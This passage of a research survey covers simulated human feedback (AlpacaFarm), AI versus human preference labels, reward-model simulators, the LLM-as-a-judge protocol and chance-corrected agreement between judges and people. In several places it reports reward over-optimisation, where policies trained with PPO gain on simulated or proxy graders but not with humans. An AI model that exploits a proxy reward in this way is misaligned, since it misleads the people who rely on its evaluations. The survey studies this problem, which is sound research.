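|---|---|---|
| PPO | Crowdworkers | 55 |
| Best-of-16 | Crowdworkers | 51 |
| PPO | Single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| SFT 10k (starting model) | None | 44 |
| PPO | Noisy simulator | 43 |

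AlpacaFarm concludes that a simulator's faithfulness to human annotators trades off against the performance of the model trained on its labels, because the simulator that better copied human inconsistency produced the worse model. Even the model trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels scored about five points lower than the one trained on human labels.

PPO training in the simulator raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated annotators, which had also supplied the training labels. Human judges found the best PPO model from the simulator no better than the model it started from. The choice of PPO as a training method still carried over to human feedback.

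Labels from the GPT-4 prompt probably produced a worse model than human labels because the prompt repeatedly disagrees with people on the same kinds of answers, and PPO amplifies those disagreements. Random noise can't be the whole reason, because crowdworkers are inconsistent too, yet their labels produced the best model. The GPT-4 prompt also matches the human majority about as often as a single crowdworker does. The difference between 50% and 55% is only about two standard errors, though, so its size is uncertain.

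A higher win rate also does not mean more accurate answers. When asked who made Berlin, the PPO model trained on simulated preferences produced an account of "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arriving around 2300 BC. The PPO model trained on human labels gave a more plausible history but wrongly identified Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their methods improved factual accuracy.

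### Limits of the original test

Dubois and colleagues list several limits of their study. The instructions were fairly simple and needed only one reply, every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B, and the human results reflect a small group of crowdworkers.

AlpacaFarm also reports that good settings for a method did not carry over to human feedback. The penalty that keeps PPO close to its starting model worked best with a coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. The paper attributes this to the scale of the reward scores, which depends on the labels. A developer can use AlpacaFarm's simulated feedback to choose PPO, but then has to tune it again on human data.

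The last limit is that AlpacaFarm assumes access to an annotator model much stronger than the one in training, which a laboratory building the strongest model doesn't have. Researchers still use this arrangement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 to simulate the human expert while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment experiments. Training directly on the expert's scores brought strong gains over roughly 100,000 samples, but further training made the answers collapse into repetitive patterns, and the researchers had to stop the runs by hand.

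### Later comparisons of human and AI labels in training

Other researchers have since tested whether AI labels can replace human ones in training, without simulating human noise. The best-known early comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which a Google team used its largest PaLM 2 model to label pairs of answers and trained the smallest on those labels. The team trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on existing human labels for the same datasets, then had people grade the resulting models.

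For summaries, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and they preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of that model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

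AI labels did better here than in AlpacaFarm, where they had a five-point deficit. The narrower tasks may have helped. The Google team also showed each pair to the AI labeller in both orders and averaged its probabilities, so an AI label could be a 60–40 preference, while a human label was only a choice of winner. The AI labels therefore contained more information per pair, so the comparison wasn't purely between human and machine judgement.

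The labeller didn't need to be much stronger than the model in training. With a labeller of the same size, people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. Dropping the reward model and having the same small labeller score each summary from 1 to 10 during training raised this to 74%. Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve results over human labels alone.

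That last result seems to depend on how the labels are combined. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected both human and model labels for 10,000 comparisons and trained a predictor of how well a reward model would perform with any given mixture of the two. Using the predictor to decide which comparisons to send to people gave better reward models than either source alone. Human labels were most useful for prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. The study measured the reward model's performance, which is only an indirect measure of people's opinion of a finished chatbot.

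*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also supports combining human and LLM feedback. It tested labelling methods against a set of trusted human labels. People working without language models matched these labels 81% and 76% of the time on the paper's two measures, while a language model guided by human work and relevant examples matched them 93% and 84% of the time. The trusted labels came from the project's own annotation process, so part of the advantage may be that the guided model had learned that project's standards.

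*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which training on AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. The study therefore recommends adding human feedback.

The training method can matter as much as the source of the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a cheaper kind of simulated preference, in which a small classifier predicts the label from a language model's internal activations. Four annotators compared models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 original human labels. With DPO, one model trained on the classifier's labels won 22% of pairs and lost 61%. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the classifier-label model won 76%. These percentages are rough because the annotators judged only 250 pairs across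 six model comparisons, or about 42 per comparison, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two results.

### Simulators that draw choices from a reward model

The comparisons above replace human labels with AI labels. Researchers who want to simulate people, as AlpacaFarm does, now often use a reward model trained on human choices instead of a prompted language model. Such a reward model takes little compute to run and is always available.

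In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) took the seven-billion-parameter reward model that AlpacaFarm had trained on its crowdworkers' labels and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained several much smaller reward models on those labels, and tested whether combining the smaller models would prevent over-optimisation.

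"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" ran every experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed. With clean labels, averaging the scores of five reward models was enough to avoid over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. With noisy labels, averaging failed, but using the lowest of the five scores still worked, as did subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. Testing only on clean labels would have made averaging look sufficient. This is a stronger argument for simulating noise than AlpacaFarm's over-optimisation curve, because nobody had tuned the noise to produce this result.

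The rate of 25% is harder to defend. Coste and colleagues justify it by noting that human annotators often disagree at least about 25% of the time, but a disagreement rate isn't an error rate. If two annotators each reverse the right answer with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 25% they disagree 37.5% of the time, and a disagreement rate of 25% needs a q of only about 15%. Disagreement of 37.5% is still within the range they cite, 60% to 75% agreement, but near its noisy end. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also uses 25% to model real-world data, so the rate has become something of a convention, although Dubois and colleagues picked it because it produced an effect.

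In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used the same AlpacaFarm reward model in place of annotators to test what happens when developers collect new labels during training. In each of four rounds, they generated answers from the latest model, labelled them and trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation shrank each round, most when they kept the old labels along with the new, but a little remained after the fourth. AlpacaFarm collected labels only once, for answers from the starting model, so outdated labels probably caused some of the over-optimisation it reports.

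### Two kinds of noise

A reward model scores two responses, and the researcher has to decide how to turn the scores into a choice. Gao and colleagues always chose the response with the higher score, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does too. Coste and colleagues did the same and then reversed a quarter of the choices. The alternative is to assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and draw each choice at random with the probability it gives.

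| Gap between the two scores | Always choose the higher | Higher score, 25% reversed | Bradley–Terry draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 88% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 95% |

Each entry is the probability that the simulator picks the higher-scoring answer. Only the Bradley–Terry draws produce fewer mistakes as the gap between scores widens, which is probably closer to how people behave than uniform flips are.

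Google DeepMind has used this kind of simulator to study how to collect feedback efficiently. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a reward model on Gemini Pro and fitted it to Anthropic's human preference data. They then used its simulated choices to train the reward model of the much smaller Gemini Nano. They used a larger model for the simulator because people may be more complex than the model used to predict their choices.

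In a larger version of this work, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to train a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method picks the pairs of answers whose outcome its reward model is least sure about, and updates the model as choices arrive. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched standard training with 200,000. By extending the fitted curves, they project that their method would need a million choices to match standard training with a billion.

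Simulation is easier than human feedback in two ways. The simulator draws choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the reward model also assumes, so the assumption is exact in simulation but only approximate for human annotators. The simulator also grades the finished models, so if its preferences differ from people's, a method that learns those preferences quickly will look efficient. AlpacaFarm's PPO model gained ten points with its own simulated graders and none with people, and Asghari and colleagues report no human grading that would rule out a similar gap. Their tenfold saving may well carry over in part, since they compared all the methods on the same simulator, but so far they have shown it only with a simulated annotator.

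Changing the simulator can change how methods rank. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) compares several ways of choosing which answers to label, first with a reward model that always picks the higher score and then with GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge. Two methods, APL and XPO, reversed their results relative to a plain online baseline. With the LLM judge, APL learned quickly at first but ended up behind the baseline, while XPO ended up ahead of it. The paper's own method came first with both simulators. Without a run using human feedback, it is impossible to tell which simulator gave the correct order for the other methods.

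## The LLM-as-a-judge protocol step by step

The protocol of Zheng and colleagues is meant only to show which of two chatbots is better, whereas AlpacaFarm imitates a crowd of annotators. The protocol needs one strong model as the judge, a fixed prompt, and a few rules for turning the judge's text into a result.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tests LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x where f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, a model that gets the first part right already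 has an answer to the second. The researchers also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

### What the judge reads and writes

In the basic prompt, the judge gets a user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Its instructions are to be impartial, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge writes a short comparison and ends with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie.

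A script searches the reply for the bracketed letter and ignores the rest. If it finds no letter, it records an error. GPT-4 produced no such errors in the team's test of position bias, but Vicuna-13B, a small open model from the same team, produced them in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. Vicuna's replies often expressed a preference in an ordinary sentence, which the script couldn't parse.

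The prompt lists six qualities without weights, so the balance between accuracy and creativity depends on the judge. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they combined these qualities into a single verdict and largely neglected safety.

### Comparing two answers, scoring one, or using a reference

Pairwise comparison is the form just described. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt in either of these forms, and the judge checks the answer or answers against it. This only makes sense where a question has a correct answer.

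Comparing every system with every other means judging n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n systems, so the number of judgements grows roughly with the square of n. On MT-Bench, each pair needs 320 judgements (80 questions × 2 turns × 2 answer orders), while single-answer grading needs 160 per system. The total grows only in proportion to n with single-answer grading, or when every system is compared with one fixed reference model, as in AlpacaFarm.

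| Systems | Pairs | Judgements, all pairs | Judgements, fixed opponent | Judgements, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 4,800 | 1,920 | 960 |
| 20 | 190 | 60,800 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 392,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

Zheng and colleagues used single scores to report each model's MT-Bench results, which ranged from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B to 8.99 for GPT-4. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, also uses single scores, to avoid running new comparisons whenever a model is added. But a judge may give the same score to two answers that a direct comparison would separate. Scores are also likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when developers change the judge model. On first-turn MT-Bench answers, GPT-4's scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both produced a winner, but only 70% of the time when ties were included.

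A direct comparison can also produce a winner when two answers hardly differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge the same answers by scoring them and by comparing them directly. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, neither of them statistically significant. The judges still picked winners in the direct comparisons, and often picked a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added irrelevant features that judges tend to like and found that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for scores. Scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse, so a small bias often won't move an answer from 7 to 8.

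Whether direct comparison or separate scoring works better also depends on the judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested several judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with a labelled winner. GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scoring, which raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 79.3%.

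### Swapping the order and adding worked examples

A judge may favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues therefore run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other combination counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls, and a tie can mean either that the judge rated the answers equal or that it gave different verdicts in the two orders.

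AlpacaFarm judges each pair only once, in random order, which takes half as many judge calls as swapping. When position alone decides the verdict, swapping produces a tie, while random order picks a winner by chance. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods give the same win rate on average. But if position decides 30% of pairs, the randomness adds an error of about 3 percentage points with 80 questions and just under 1 point with 805. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), whose judges include the much newer GPT-5.1, still runs both orders before recording a win, a loss or a tie.

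Worked examples can make a judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues put three sample judgements in the prompt: one where A wins, one where B wins and one tie. On a deliberately hard test with very similar answers, GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 77.5% of pairs, up from 65.0%. But the longer prompt cost four times as much, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before, and GPT-3.5 just switched from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. The researchers left the examples out of their standard prompt.

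### Why a judge accepts wrong answers to problems it can solve

Neither of these safeguards helps if the judge gets the facts wrong in both orders. To test for this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
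|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Judge solves the problem first, in the same reply | 6 of 20 |
| Judge's own solution, written separately, serves as a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 misjudged answers to some problems it could solve itself. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked to solve the problem on its own. The two assistants had answered $115 and $295. As a judge, GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second assistant right.

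The likely reason is that a language model chooses each word based on all the text before it. When it judges answers instead of solving the problem alone, that text includes two proposed answers as well as the question. The model becomes more likely to write a number that appears in those answers, so its calculation isn't an independent check.

Telling the judge to solve the problem first helps only partly, because the assistants' answers are still in the prompt. In one example, two assistants were asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One correctly answered 19, and the other gave a tidy derivation ending in 20. GPT-4 had found 19 on its own, but as the judge it repeated the wrong derivation almost word for word, including the miscount, even though it was told to work independently.

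The reference method removes the source of the error by having the judge first write a solution from the question alone. A script then pastes that solution into a second prompt with the two answers, so the judge mainly has to compare results. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is too large to be luck, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance with so few questions.

A reference can still be wrong, in which case the judge may mark correct answers down. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the opposite problem, in which a judge's own knowledge can interfere when it should grade by the reference in its prompt.

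### Showing a conversation with two turns

To judge answers to a follow-up question, the judge needs to know what each assistant said earlier. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier answers. In one case, a user asked for five ideas for turning artworks into experiences for children, then asked for a plan for "your second example". One assistant's second example was a painting by Dalí, and it wrote a plan for that. GPT-4 marked it down because it confused that example with the other assistant's second example, the Mona Lisa.

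The final version puts both turns into one prompt. It shows the whole conversation with Assistant A, then the one with Assistant B, and includes an instruction for the judge to focus on the second question. This greatly reduced the confusion. Any reference answer also covers both turns.

### One comparison from prompt to result

Zheng and colleagues publish a complete example that shows how the steps fit together. The question is about business etiquette in Japan, and the systems compared are GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B.

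1. The researchers collect one answer from each system. The question has no single correct answer, so they use the default prompt without a reference.
2. A script puts GPT-3.5's answer in the first position. GPT-4 calls it more detailed, says that it covers a wider range of topics, and prefers it.
3. The script swaps the answers and sends the prompt again. GPT-4 now says that Vicuna's answer is more detailed and covers a wider range of topics, and prefers that one.
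4. The script translates each verdict back into the name of a system, since the letter A stood for a different one each time.
5. The two verdicts disagree, so the script records a tie.

GPT-3.5 would have won if GPT-4 had chosen it both times, and lost if GPT-4 had chosen Vicuna both times. GPT-4 gave nearly the same reasons for both verdicts, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a verdict is sound. After all the questions, the researchers compute each system's win rate, with or without ties. Leaving ties out makes a judge look more decisive because it drops the pairs on which the judge was unsure.

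### Reading the judge's probabilities

The protocol keeps only the letter or number that the judge writes. But before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word it could write next, and some providers make the most likely ones available. For a judge that answers yes or no, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses

p(yes) = total probability of "yes" words / (total probability of "yes" words + total probability of "no" words)

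A bare "yes" could mean 51% or 99%, so it loses most of the information that would help to rank answers.

When the judge assigns scores, one can average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of an 8, and another a 55% chance of a 7 and a 45% chance of a 6. Their most likely scores tie at 7, but their weighted averages are 7.45 and 6.55.

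Wang and colleagues tested four judges and found that taking the average of a judge's possible scores did better than taking its most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored each answer separately without first writing an explanation, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. Llama's highest-probability scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the average picked the right winner on 69% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so the expected gain is 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points observed.

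Instead of calling every inconsistent verdict a tie, one can also average the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and 45% in the other, the average is 67.5% and A wins. In a version of the pairwise prompt that allowed ties, averaging before choosing the verdict raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, so the inconsistent verdicts still contained useful information. But forcing a winner on such pairs made the errors more confident. Wang and colleagues got the best overall results by keeping the averaged preference as a number.

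These numbers are better for ranking answers than as literal probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.27 across 490 comparisons. When the judge's word probabilities gave the first answer about a 3% chance of winning, that answer won 31% of the time. Asking the judge to write down a probability reduced the error to 0.12.

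Scales that run to 100 can also cause parsing errors. A model may write 85 as two tokens, 8 and 5, and a script that reads only the first token would then record an 8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports catching this problem before any scoring began. Otherwise, its quality filter would have rejected every answer without an error message. The researchers restricted the judge's output to a fixed format and read the full number it wrote.

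### Choosing a scale

Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 without testing others. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently gives higher scores.

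| Scale | Agreement, all items | Agreement, MT-Bench items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. Only 25 items came from each source, so I would not read much into how the scales ranked on any one source. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The judges' own verdicts also changed with the scale. After rescaling, their MT-Bench scores on the three scales agreed at only 0.740 on average, so comparing results from studies that use different scales is risky.

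A finer scale doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. When Wang and colleagues replaced a nine-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7% using the average score, and from 84.0% to 81.7% using the most likely score. For pairwise verdicts, Llama was most accurate with two options, at 74.2%. Its accuracy fell to 73.2% when a tie was allowed, and to 70.0% with five degrees of preference.

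*ResearchRubrics* (2025) also favours a coarse scale for checking whether a research report meets specific criteria. Agreement between judges and people was about 20 percentage points higher with yes-or-no grades than when a third grade was added for partial success. Part of the difference arises because two raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer grades.

### Written rubrics

A rubric lists criteria and describes what counts as good or bad on each, rather than asking for a general judgment of quality. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement between the judge and people changes when researchers edit the judge's rubric but not the human one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the judge and people rank everything in the same order and around 0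 if their rankings are unrelated.

For one set of school essays, one study had the judge score each criterion in a separate request, then added background information and three sample essays to the prompt. With these additions, GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Across the study's tests, examples and context tended to help and complicated criteria tended to hurt, but a rubric that works well for one judge may not work well for another.

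Judges can also apply a clear rubric differently from people. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three LLM judges with experts on research plans. When the experts said a plan failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but the judges were stricter about what counted as meeting a criterion. The researchers think the judges and experts treat partly met criteria differently.

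A rubric has to be checked against human judgments even when the LLM judges agree with each other. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified rubrics without using human labels, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

### Training a model to judge

Developers can train the judge instead of improving the prompt. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and had it choose directly between A, B and a tie, which eliminated unreadable replies. The fine-tuned model gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 65% of pairs, up from 16% at best before training. This matched GPT-4's consistency with the default prompt.

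Newer methods train the reasoning that leads to the verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, without any human preferences. For maths problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. For ordinary requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which produced a plausible but poorer answer to the original. One reward required the right verdict in both orders, so training included the swap. They also trained a version that scores one answer at a time and so can't favour an answer because of its position.

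Training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs where one answer was objectively correct. On 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy went from 65.9% to 66.3%, a change no larger than sampling error. The smaller 8B model improved on both, from 54.7% to 59.2% on the objective pairs and from 56.4% to 60.3% on the human votes. Learning to spot mistakes barely helped the larger judge predict what people like, which isn't surprising given that its training pairs contained no human choices.

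### Long reasoning before the verdict

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers can switch this on without training the model as a judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared this reasoning with the older safeguards, using the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on RewardBench. The first four columns give accuracy in percent, and the last gives computation relative to the plain prompt.

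| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Reference by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Long reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

Long reasoning added 10.5 points on average, compared with 4.5 for the worked examples, and used far less compute. On safety, a rubric worked better, probably because the judge has to apply a policy rather than work out an answer. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat questions with every method, which is worse than guessing.

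Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also found that reasoning helped mostly in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made verdicts worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in their datasets, and its advantage shrank as the judge got larger. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges on images and text, likewise reports modest effects for models of about 30 billion parameters, one of which did slightly worse on open-ended tasks.

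Asking a judge for a short explanation before the score can lower its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that it did so in 30 of 40 comparisons when they used the average score, with Llama losing 6.6 points on RewardBench. Once a judge has argued for one view, its probabilities bunch around the matching score, so averaging adds little. But Llama did better with the explanation when it compared two answers directly, scoring 74.2% with it and 68.6% without. The advice to reason first, which Zheng and colleagues built into every prompt, therefore holds up best for maths, coding and small judges making direct comparisons.

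Developers can have the judge reason at length on some questions and not others. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to make that choice for each question. On questions like those in its training data, this was at least as accurate as always reasoning at length, at roughly half the cost.

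## How much judges and people agree once chance and human disagreement are counted

The best-known figure for agreement between LLM judges and people is "over 80%". Zheng and colleagues reported it and concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The figure excludes every comparison that either GPT-4 or the person called a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 and people agreed 66% of the time.

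### What the 80% figure counts

For MT-Bench, six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 questions. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. Each person judged answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. For Chatbot Arena, the researchers drew another 3,000 votes at random from the 30,000 that visitors to the site had cast.

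Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. An LLM judge's inconsistent verdicts again counted as ties.

| Who is compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench second turn | 66% | 85% |
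| Two people, MT-Bench second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena voter | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and an Arena voter | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

On the first turn of MT-Bench, leaving out ties removes 36% of the votes. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the labeller both called a tie on only about a third of the removed votes. So GPT-4 was good at picking the labeller's preferred answer when both chose a winner, but much worse at recognising when a person would call a tie.

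Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Arena votes, GPT-4's agreement with people is at least ten points higher than that of GPT-3.5 or Claude when ties are counted, but only three or four points higher when they are left out. The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places, so more of their verdicts were counted as ties and left out. This left 63% of GPT-4's votes, 51% of GPT-3.5's and 48% of Claude's. A judge that is consistent only on easy pairs can therefore score well when ties are left out.

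The number of human ties also depends on how the experiment is set up. Labellers were asked on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, and they could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. Skipping probably raised agreement somewhat, since people tend to skip the hard cases.

When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the page showed GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That's possible, but the labellers saw only an argument against their own choice, and GPT-4 can write a plausible argument for either side, as it did in the example about Japanese business etiquette.

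### Easy and hard pairs of systems

Agreement also depends on how much the two systems differ in quality. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. The 85% average therefore partly reflects which models were in the study, since some pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, are easy to judge.

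Developers mostly need a judge for hard comparisons, such as last week's version of a model against this week's. For those, 70% agreement is more realistic. People presumably agree with each other less on these pairs too, so judge error doesn't explain the whole drop from 100% to 70%.

### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

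Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance would give, and negative for anything worse. To get chance agreement, take how often each judge uses a label, multiply the two shares, and add up the products over all labels. If both judges choose each of two answers half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Then 65% agreement gives

κ = (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

and 85% gives 0.70. AlpacaFarm's 65% for its simulator and 66% for a single crowdworker become 0.30 and 0.32.

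If A, B and tie are equally common, chance agreement is one third. GPT-4's 66% agreement with people on MT-Bench then corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, and the 63% agreement between two people corresponds to 0.45. By a common convention, both count as moderate agreement (0.41 to 0.60) and fall short of substantial agreement (0.61 to 0.80), though the cutoffs are arbitrary.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who each choose label A 95% of the time and label B 5% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

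For pairwise comparisons in random order with no ties, the two labels come up about equally often, so kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. It then adds no new information and can't change which of two judges looks better. But it does make a raw agreement of 65% harder to mistake for a good score, because the corresponding kappa is only 0.30.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements over 118 runs. They used three benchmarks:

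- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by people according to preference
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs labelled by which answer is objectively correct
- RewardBench, with 2,981 of its pairs in random order

The table has nine of the 21 judges, with each judge's rank in brackets. Raw agreement leaves out ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, κ | JudgeBench, κ | RewardBench, κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
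| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
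| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, with an average gap of 38.6 points. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

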